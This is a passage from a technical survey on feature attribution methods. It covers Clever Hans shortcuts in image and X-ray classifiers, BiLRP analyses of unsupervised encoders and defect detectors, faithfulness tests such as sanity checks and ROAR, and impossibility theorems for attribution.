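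Later versions generate better images. Knopov cites one that replaces the noisy sampling with a deterministic search and reaches an FID of about 9, and others that combine energy-based models with diffusion. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines the joint objective with adversarial training. But *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) still describes JEM's images as worse than those of dedicated generative models and its sampling as a bottleneck. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) also notes that researchers have tested these models almost only on images.

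Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) used JEMs to compare training objectives in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained 11 models with the same architecture, varying the weight α of the density term from 0 (classification only) to 1 (density only). They then compared the models' attribution maps with maps of where people had clicked to mark the informative parts of photographs. The two kinds of map agreed best at α = 0.3. At α = 0 the attribution maps were diffuse and fragmented, and at high values they lost focus on the object. The experiment shows that some density training makes attribution maps look more like human ones, but not that those maps describe the model's decisions more accurately.

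### Does a saliency map show why one class won?

A saliency map of the horse logit could mark the grass in the horse photograph as more important than the mane, even though the grass did not favor horse over cow. This happens, for example, if brightening a grass pixel raises both logits at a rate of 2, while brightening a mane pixel raises the horse logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the cow logit at the same rate. The difference between the logits then has a derivative of 0 for the grass pixel and 2 for the mane pixel. Under the density reading, brightening the grass makes the image more probable in both classes equally, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

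Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients, or to use them only with score matching or a gradient penalty. This advice is too broad if it includes differences between logits, because adding g to every logit leaves those differences unchanged. For example, when Arras and colleagues tested language models on singular and plural verbs, they explained the difference between the two logits, so adding g would not affect their results.

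The advice may also overstate the danger for single logits in networks that nobody has tampered with. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to logit i is P(i | x) minus 1 for the correct class, and P(i | x) for any other class. These derivatives sum to zero. If the last layer computes f_i(x) = w_i · h(x) + b_i from the activations h(x), plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors w_i. That sum usually starts out small, and a penalty on large weights shrinks it further, so the average of all the logits should stay small too. (Training algorithms that rescale each weight's update separately, such as Adam, can break this rule.)

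A logit in such a network is roughly the difference between one class and the average of all classes. In the original two-class example, the logits x_1 and −x_1 average to zero, and the gradient of the first, (1, 0), is exactly half the gradient of their difference. With 1,000 classes, the average includes teapots and aircraft as well as cows. A map of the horse logit may then highlight features that separate animals from objects, even if they don't separate horses from cows. Explaining why the network chose "horse" rather than "cow" requires subtracting the cow logit from the horse logit before computing the map.

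## Spurious features in supervised and unsupervised models

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. He consistently answered correctly, but investigators found that he was reading gestures that his trainer and other people made unknowingly. A model shows the Clever Hans effect when it makes a right prediction for a wrong reason, usually because it depends on a spurious feature, which helps prediction on the available data but has nothing to do with the task. Such a model can fail when conditions change.

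Developers usually test a model on held-out data, a random part of the collection that they keep out of training. A spurious feature is as common there as in the training data, so using it raises the model's test score. Suppose a fifth of the horse photographs in a collection carry a tag naming their source. One classifier recognizes 70% of horses by their shape. Another does too, but also labels every tagged photograph "horse". The first finds 70% of the horses in the held-out photographs, and the second finds 76%. Both find 70% in untagged photographs from elsewhere, and the second would mistake a tagged car for a horse.

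### Source tags and hospital markers

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found such a classifier. They compared a deep network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed that the deep network responded to the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier responded mostly to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

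Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, so spectral relevance analysis groups similar heatmaps automatically. For horses it found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also revealed a problem that manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed. The deep network needed square inputs, so software padded the borders of each picture, and the network had learned to recognize aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding. Changing the type of padding strongly affected its output.

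In medicine, the hospital an image comes from can be a spurious feature. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone and 0.815 on images from a third hospital. Another network identified the source of over 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

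Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, results improved on pooled test images but not at the third hospital. Their heatmaps showed that laterality labels, which mark the left or right side of the body, helped identify the hospital. Comparing results between hospitals would have revealed the problem even without heatmaps.

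DeGrave, Janizek and Lee made more use of attribution in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They built COVID-19 detectors in a common way, taking all positive images from a GitHub collection and all negative ones from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another dataset. Saliency maps sometimes marked the lungs, but often marked laterality labels, arrows and the edges of the image. As a check, they swapped the laterality labels of a positive and a negative image, which changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

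A heatmap centred on the lungs would not have proved that these models were detecting disease, because it shows only where the evidence lies, and the same pixels can carry signs of both the disease and the X-ray machine. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks still learned differences between sources after the images were cropped to the lungs. One possible reason is that every X-ray machine leaves its own signature on the whole image.

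### Dividing a similarity among pairs of features

Unsupervised models can also show the Clever Hans effect, even though they receive no labels for a tag to correlate with. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found it in both image encoders and defect detectors. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of its authors work.

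Kauffmann and colleagues explain the similarity that an encoder Φ assigns to two images x and x′, which is the inner product of their representations:

Φ(x) · Φ(x′) = Σ_k Φ_k(x) Φ_k(x′)

Their method, BiLRP, divides this number among pairs of features, one from each image. Ordinary LRP first divides every activation Φ_k(x) among the features of x and every Φ_k(x′) among those of x′. The contribution of feature i in one image together with feature i′ in the other is then

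R_ii′ = Σ_k R_i(Φ_k(x)) · R_i′(Φ_k(x′))

Suppose each X-ray has two features, the amount of text t and the appearance of the lungs l, and the encoder computes Φ = (3t + l, l). Image A has t = 2 and l = 1, so its representation is (7, 1). Image B has t = 1 and l = 1, so its representation is (4, 1). Their similarity is 28 + 1 = 29, which BiLRP divides as follows:

| | Text in B | Lungs in B |
|---|---|---|
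| Text in A | 18 | 6 |
| Lungs in A | 3 | 2 |

Most of the similarity comes from text that appears in both images. An ordinary attribution for image A, with B's representation held fixed, would give only the row totals, 24 for text and 5 for lungs, without showing which feature of B each part of A matched. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs between them, so Kauffmann and colleagues add up the pixel contributions within patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most.

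### Text on X-rays, logos on trucks, people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier with data from the same two sources that DeGrave and colleagues used. They used the representation of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions, rather than training a whole network. They count PubMedCLIP as unsupervised because it uses no diagnosis labels, though captions give more guidance than images alone. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on the NIH images, but on the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was 75.2% and its false positive rate was 40%.

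That 40% is ten errors on only 25 negative GitHub images in the test set, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 21% to 61%. But all ten false positives in the test set came from GitHub, so the false positive rate very likely differs between sources.

BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays to written annotations. The classifier's output is a weighted sum of such similarities to its training images, so it can also depend on annotations. LRP heatmaps of the classifier marked some annotations as evidence for COVID-19 and others, in the upper right corner, as evidence against it. Most negative training images came from the NIH. The GitHub negatives have different annotations, so they lack the corner annotations that count against COVID-19. This explanation fits the classifier's errors, but DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps are stronger evidence of what a network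 uses, because they changed the images.

Kauffmann and colleagues did change the images for another task, telling apart eight kinds of truck. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of both pictures. They therefore added a similar logo to all 400 test pictures and measured the accuracy of classifiers built on four encoders. On a second task, with 16 kinds of fish, the encoders often matched the people holding the fish, so they also tested pictures with and without people. The table gives accuracy in percent:

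| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing. With the logo, CLIP's classifier made 78 errors, and in about 43 of them (55%) it mistook another vehicle for a garbage truck. For the other encoders, such mistakes made up less than 15% of errors.

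The fish results are less clear. To stop the presence of a person from predicting the kind of fish, Kauffmann and colleagues reweighted the classes in the pictures with people. All four encoders were less accurate on both the pictures with people and those without than on the full test set. Part of this drop must come from the reweighting, because otherwise the accuracy on the full set would lie between the other two. SimCLR did no worse on pictures with people than on those without. Only Barlow Twins did worse, by 5.5 points. In over 70% of its errors, it predicted one of the six kinds of fish that people most often hold, which also fits the explanation. The figure for the supervised network was 55%, but that network had the advantage of having already learned these classes from ImageNet's labels.

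Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the cause mainly to the training methods. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give two random crops of one picture similar representations. A person in the middle appears in most crops and is enough to match them, while a logo in the corner is often cropped out. The encoders react differently to the same logo, which supports this explanation, but CLIP also trained on different pictures than SimCLR, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

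To repair CLIP, they removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. Removing five maps restored accuracy on trucks with logos to 85.0% without lowering accuracy on the original pictures. Removing twenty lowered both accuracies to 81.2%. They prefer to repair the encoder instead of each classifier, so that every later use benefits. But text is spurious only for some tasks, and a program that reads street signs would need the removed features.

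### Explaining a defect detector in frequencies

The defect detectors learn from pictures of flawless products and flag pictures that look different. Kauffmann and colleagues studied one called D2Neighbors, whose anomaly score is a soft minimum over the squared distances from the input to the training images. LRP can divide this score among pixels, as it does for the support vector machine rewritten as a network. It assigned most of the score to the defects but a noticeable part to the background, and the pixel scores did not explain why.

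A virtual layer restates the explanation in other terms. It converts the input to a new set of features and immediately back again, so the model's output stays the same, but relevance propagation can stop halfway and divide the score among the new features. Here the new features are frequencies. The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of patterns v_k, from uniform grey at the lowest frequency to fine ripples at the highest. If Δ is the difference between the input and a training image, the squared distance is

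‖Δ‖² = Σ_k (v_k · Δ)²

and the part that belongs to pixel i and frequency k is Δ_i v_ki (v_k · Δ). For two pixels there are two patterns, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If Δ = (3, 1), the squared distance of 10 divides like this:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| High frequency | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The bottom row shows the usual explanation by pixel, and the last column shows the explanation by frequency. In the real detector, the true defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. The high frequencies came from harmless details such as wood grain, specks on pills and individual toothbrush bristles.

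Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by changing how the pictures were resized. The original method was crude: it picks single pixels and leaves a lot of fine noise. They switched to a better method that smooths the picture as it shrinks. Across five kinds of product, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Smoother pictures have less high-frequency content, so every anomaly score drops, and many defective products fall below the threshold for an alarm.

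The source tag was a spurious feature that predicted the label, whereas the fine noise in this case occurs in flawless and defective products alike and mainly shifts their scores. Suppose flawless products score 10, defective ones score 14, and the threshold is 12. If better resizing lowers every score by 3, the detector misses all the defects, but lowering the threshold to 9 would catch them again. The rise in missed defects therefore doesn't measure how much worse the detector became at ranking products.

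Other detectors had the same weakness to different degrees. With absolute differences instead of squared ones, the score fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74, because many small differences then count for more. PatchCore, which compares patches by the activations of a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring all pictures before training and testing fixed the problem. With the new resizing, D2Neighbors then scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96, above its original score. Blurring should work if the defects are larger than the noise, but it could erase a hairline crack.

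### Does the explanation match the defect?

An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, tried to measure the effect. It used pictures in which people had outlined the true defect, and defined

Clever Hans score = AUROC − agreement between explanation and defect

with both terms in percent. The agreement is the cosine similarity between the heatmap, with negative values set to zero, and the outlined region. If the defect fills one of four equal patches and the heatmap marks all four equally, the cosine is 0.5. A detector with an AUROC of 95% would then score 45. These were the highest scores for each kind of detector on photographs of industrial products:

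| Detector | Product | AUROC | Agreement | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

According to the study, the three models rely on spurious features for different reasons. With many pixels, an input is about equally far from all the training images, so the kernel density estimator's soft minimum of the squared distances is close to their average, which equals the squared distance from the mean image plus a constant. Wood grain never matches the mean image, and it affects this distance more than a few small holes do. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs a picture, then uses the reconstruction error as its score. It could reconstruct a large contamination in a bottle more easily than some harmless details at the rim. The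 deep one-class model measures distance between learned features, which may not capture the defect. On a broken zipper, it responded more to the edge of the fabric than to the opening.

Averaging the three detectors' scores gave a lower Clever Hans score than the deep model's, but also a lower AUROC. A detector can improve its Clever Hans score by getting worse at detection. The score also penalizes a detector that recognizes a large stain by its edge alone, which may be a good way to find stains.

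### Spurious features that nobody suspects

The researchers in these studies knew how to read heatmaps and often knew what kind of flaw to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They called a model "spurious" if adding the feature to pictures it had put in other classes made it move more than 85% of them to that class, and "normal" if it moved fewer than 10% for every feature.

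Their first comparison used pictures with the tag. A perfect explanation of a spurious model would mark only the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap resembled that ideal (0 means no resemblance, 1 a perfect match). The first number in each cell is for the spurious model and the second for the normal one:

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
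| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps mark the tag almost as strongly when the model does not depend on it as when it does. For dogs, the gradient maps of the normal model were even closer to the ideal. Someone who sees a bright tag still has to remove it and check the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the viewer knew about it.

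The second comparison used pictures without the planted feature, to imitate a user who has never seen it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the spurious and normal models' heatmaps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown feature. But no heatmap can mark a tag that is not in the picture, so the result partly reflects the choice of pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues found their tag because they looked at training pictures that contained it. Interpreting the similarity values would also require knowing how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ.

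*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective after all. It compares explanations from spurious and normal models with a measure that applies to every type of explanation. But a person might not notice the flaw in one model even when the difference between the two is measurable, and users rarely have a clean model for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues did test people. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the model might depend on a spurious feature and others did not. These are the median answers for spurious models:

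| Explanation | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names, such as "stripes". Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject the spurious model. Without a warning, users of SmoothGrad and TCAV still rated spurious models lower than normal ones, with medians of 3 and 4, while participants without an explanation gave both a 4. However, a rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

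More systematic searches may do better than people looking at single heatmaps. Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used interpretability methods to find and reduce models' dependence on planted and real artifacts in four medical datasets. The models included recent vision transformers. Success with known artifacts doesn't show how many unknown ones a search would miss.

### What an explanation adds to testing on subgroups

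Computing the error rate for each source would have revealed the false positives on GitHub X-rays without BiLRP. A subgroup test like this measures how much harm a spurious feature does, which a heatmap cannot. But the tester must know which groups to compare, and medical collections often lack records of where each image came from. BiLRP suggested that text was a problem without using those records or a diagnosis. The truck experiment combined an explanation with a subgroup test. The explanation suggested the logo as a possible spurious feature, and adding the logo to every picture created a subgroup for measuring its effect.

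Explanations can also point to possible shortcuts that a test at a new hospital would miss. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays, and that the difference was similar in both of their datasets, so a network could use position as a shortcut in either one. Saliency maps highlighted the shoulders, and moving the collarbone region to the top of an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. They suspect that a patient's sex could be a similar shortcut, since networks can recognize it in X-rays from different hospitals. A saliency map is less likely to reveal this shortcut, because the signs of sex are spread over much of the chest and overlap with the areas a doctor would examine.

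## Tests of faithfulness and proofs of what attribution cannot do

Pasting a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari tested one suspicion about one classifier. To rely on an attribution method without a specific suspicion to test, we need to know that it is faithful, meaning that its scores agree with what the model computes. We have no correct attributions to compare those scores with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which features mattered would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers instead test for effects that a faithful explanation should have.

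### Randomizing the weights

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

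Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Its maps stayed nearly the same even when all the weights were random, so they can't help anyone find a fault in the weights.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar to the original, but the ranking by signed value lost all correlation with it almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so with a black baseline they assign zero to the black background of a handwritten digit whatever the weights are. The shape of the digit therefore survives, and a viewer could easily mistake the new map for the old one.

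Researchers still use the test. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to a weather-forecasting network and found that maps from integrated gradients became almost constant, as they should. The paper treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of the image classifier VGG16. Maps from its own method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure. But their similarity was only about 0.5 by SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look.

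*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against ranking methods by this test. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, so a method that returned fresh random noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Noisy gradients benefit from the same effect. A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should get zero both before and after randomization. In a test that blurred parts of the image, guided backpropagation and LRP clearly did better than the gradient methods that pass the randomization test.

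The choice of task may explain why a map stays the same when every layer is random, which the argument about lower layers does not. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined several objects in one image and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each trained network had learned to classify, and gave visibly different maps for a random network. When an image has a single object on a plain background, there may be little else for a map to highlight.

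### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the output at each step. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

The beer-review model outputs 0.9 if "great" and "smell" are both present, otherwise 0.8 if "fragrant" is present, and otherwise 0. Shapley values rank "fragrant" first, while occlusion ranks "great" and "smell" first.

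| Order | Output during deletion | Output during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| fragrant, great, smell, glass | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |
| great, smell, fragrant, glass | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The Shapley order has the lower average during deletion (0.36 against 0.50) and the higher average during insertion (0.68 against 0.54), so it does better on both tests.

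*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran both tests on 30 sales histories drawn at random from 174,685. Masking time points in order of attribution changed the forecasts far faster than masking them in random order. But random order is a weak baseline, because a rule that always masked the most recent weeks first would probably beat it too, without using the model.

The larger problem is that the altered input may be unlike the data the network was trained on, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

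*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion and insertion rankings of attribution methods are also highly sensitive to the replacement value. A deletion test favors a method whose baseline matches that value, as the two-pixel picture of a black camera on a white wall shows. The score is the wall pixel minus the camera pixel. If deletion means painting a pixel black, only deleting the wall changes the score, and integrated gradients with a black baseline ranks the wall first. With white as both the replacement value and the baseline, the same is true of the camera.

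Even with a fixed replacement, different explanations can score best under different criteria. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies cases in which one explanation is strictly better than another by one criterion and strictly worse by a second. Two of its criteria apply to a selected set of features. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the set remains, and should be small. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the set is removed, and should be large. In the beer review, keeping only "great" and "smell" leaves the output unchanged, but removing them lowers it by just 0.1. Keeping only "great" and "fragrant" lowers the output by 0.1, while removing them lowers it by the full 0.9. The first pair is better by sufficiency and the second by comprehensiveness, and both results describe the model correctly.

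A method can also be optimised for the test itself. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce rankings that score well on deletion- and insertion-style objectives. Good curves are then weak evidence that the maps are right, and the paper adds other measures to show that its results are not artefacts of the training objective.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to separate lost information from strange-looking inputs. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

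1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-rated pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour in all of them.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map is supposed to be.

They trained five networks for each setting on three collections of photographs. Removing the pixels that plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation rated highest hurt accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better, but two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

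The obvious objection is that the new network is not the one under study. Suppose the original model computes f = x_1, and x_2 is an exact copy of x_1. The correct explanation names x_1. When x_1 is removed, the new model learns to use x_2, so accuracy stays the same and the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both points, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, and that testing many removal levels should reveal redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy.

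The shape of the removed region may also reveal the class. If a perfect map marks exactly the horse's pixels, removing them leaves a horse-shaped patch of plain colour, which a new network could learn to recognize. This might be one reason some methods did worse than random.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a more damaging problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, whose results they updated for a 2026 workshop. Blurring an attribution map uses neither the model nor the image, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the maximum over each small neighbourhood improved it in 74. In ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce distortions from the removal itself, the counts were 78 and 76.

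The shape of the removed area explains much of this. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Neither choice of pixels depends on the model. A scattered pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours, but a missing block may contain the bird's whole head. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so the shape of the maps may explain part of the winning methods' success.

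### Data with known answers

Researchers can also check tests of faithfulness on data built so that the relevant features are known. Hooker and colleagues generated inputs with 16 features, only four of them related to the label, and removed features using the worst ranking, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone. This result favoured ROAR, which retrains the model, though the data had none of the spatial blocks that can distort ROAR's results.

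*XU-RS* (2026) uses invented questions to check explanations of a language model's uncertainty. Its 960 examples describe fictional medical conditions in paired versions, with and without the one test result that distinguishes the conditions, so a good attribution should credit that result. But adding a sentence shifts the later words to new positions, while the attribution calculation keeps the positions of the original prompt. If the model's uncertainty about the shorter version depends on those positions, the attributions add up to the wrong difference in uncertainty.

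Knowing how the data were generated also doesn't tell researchers what the network learned from them. A network may ignore a relevant feature that has a copy, or correctly use a suppressor that has no relation to the label. An explanation that marks the suppressor is then scored as wrong if the answer key lists features associated with the label, but as right if it lists features the model needs. Before using such data to test faithfulness, researchers have to intervene on the planted features to check that the trained model depends on them. A method that passes on simple planted patterns, as GAMA did with AND motifs, may still fail on real ones.

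When features can be changed one at a time, attributions can be checked against the measured effects of those changes instead of against known correct answers. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP this way on 116 features learned by a sparse autoencoder. SHAP values had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and no significant correlation with their direction. In the linear case, the model's weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. These results may not hold for input features such as pixels or words.

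No attribution method ranked first in all the comparisons from 2025 and 2026. For language models, the ranking changed with the model in tests by Arras and colleagues, and with the length of the text in tests by You and colleagues. Anyone who needs the best method for a particular model has to decide first which question the method should answer, then run a test that matches that question.

### Why complete attributions can be no better than guessing

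In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examine what a person could conclude from a perfectly calculated attribution. The person sees the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, for example that the output rises as feature j increases or that it falls.

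The theorem has three assumptions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature is continuous, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich. It contains functions that behave as either hypothesis describes near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

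Three models of a single feature show why the theorem holds. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and each model is made of straight lines:

- Model A is f = x.
- Model B is f = 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and f = 2 − x above that.
- Model C is f = 3 − 2.75x up to x = 0.8 and f = x above that.

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Attribution | Derivative at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
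| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1.1 | −2 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). Models A and B both get 1, although a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Models A and C are identical everywhere above 0.8 but get attributions of opposite sign. If there are other features, we can let the models ignore them, and the two axioms force the same attributions.

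Suppose someone who sees an attribution of 1 answers "rising" with probability q. She is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q, so the two success rates add up to 1, just as they would if she tossed a coin without looking at the model. The theorem shows that, for any way of reading the attribution, the lowest success rate over all models that fit the first hypothesis and the lowest over all models that fit the second add up to at most 1. "No better than random guessing" refers to this worst-case limit, and does not imply that attributions for the networks people train mislead them half of the time.

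Caraker and colleagues found that, with correlated features, equally accurate models get different feature rankings. This differs from the result here, in which models that behave differently get the same attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues also look beyond the worst case. They state that for the curves f = ax^n − x, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the derivative between 25% and 50% of the time. They require the average of X^n over the baseline values to lie between 1/2 and 1. This condition is not quite enough, because with n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs disagree only 2% of the time. The claim holds if the baseline values also average zero.

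Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each and 20 test examples. One task was to tell whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and the other was to find features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

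The first task is stricter than necessary because it assumes that increasing a feature with a high attribution will raise the output. Even for the linear model f = 3x, this interpretation fails half of the time if the baseline is the average. If the average is 0, the attribution at x = −1 is −3, yet increasing x raises the output. Dividing the attribution by the difference between x and the baseline would give the correct slope of 3. Integrated gradients may have generally done better with each feature's minimum as the baseline because no value lies below it. People do misread attributions in this way, so the experiment is relevant to practice, but its results depend on this interpretation as well as on the attribution method.

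### Asking the model directly

In the table of three models, the derivative still distinguishes A from B, and so does a single evaluation at 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the task precisely and then query the model for it.

Suppose the question is whether the output responds to a feature at all within a range of width δ. A user can set the feature to n random values in that range and report a dependence if the output ever changes. This never produces a false alarm. If the model's slope is at most L and a change of ε would matter, the formula in the paper gives the probability of finding a real dependence as

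1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

For a slope of at most 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five evaluations give a probability of 92%. For ten features that may matter only in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the paper estimates that a probability of about 90% requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method would be impractical for whole photographs. Attribution can still help by suggesting which few pixels to query, as the heatmaps of the source tag did.

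### What the axioms force, and an alternative

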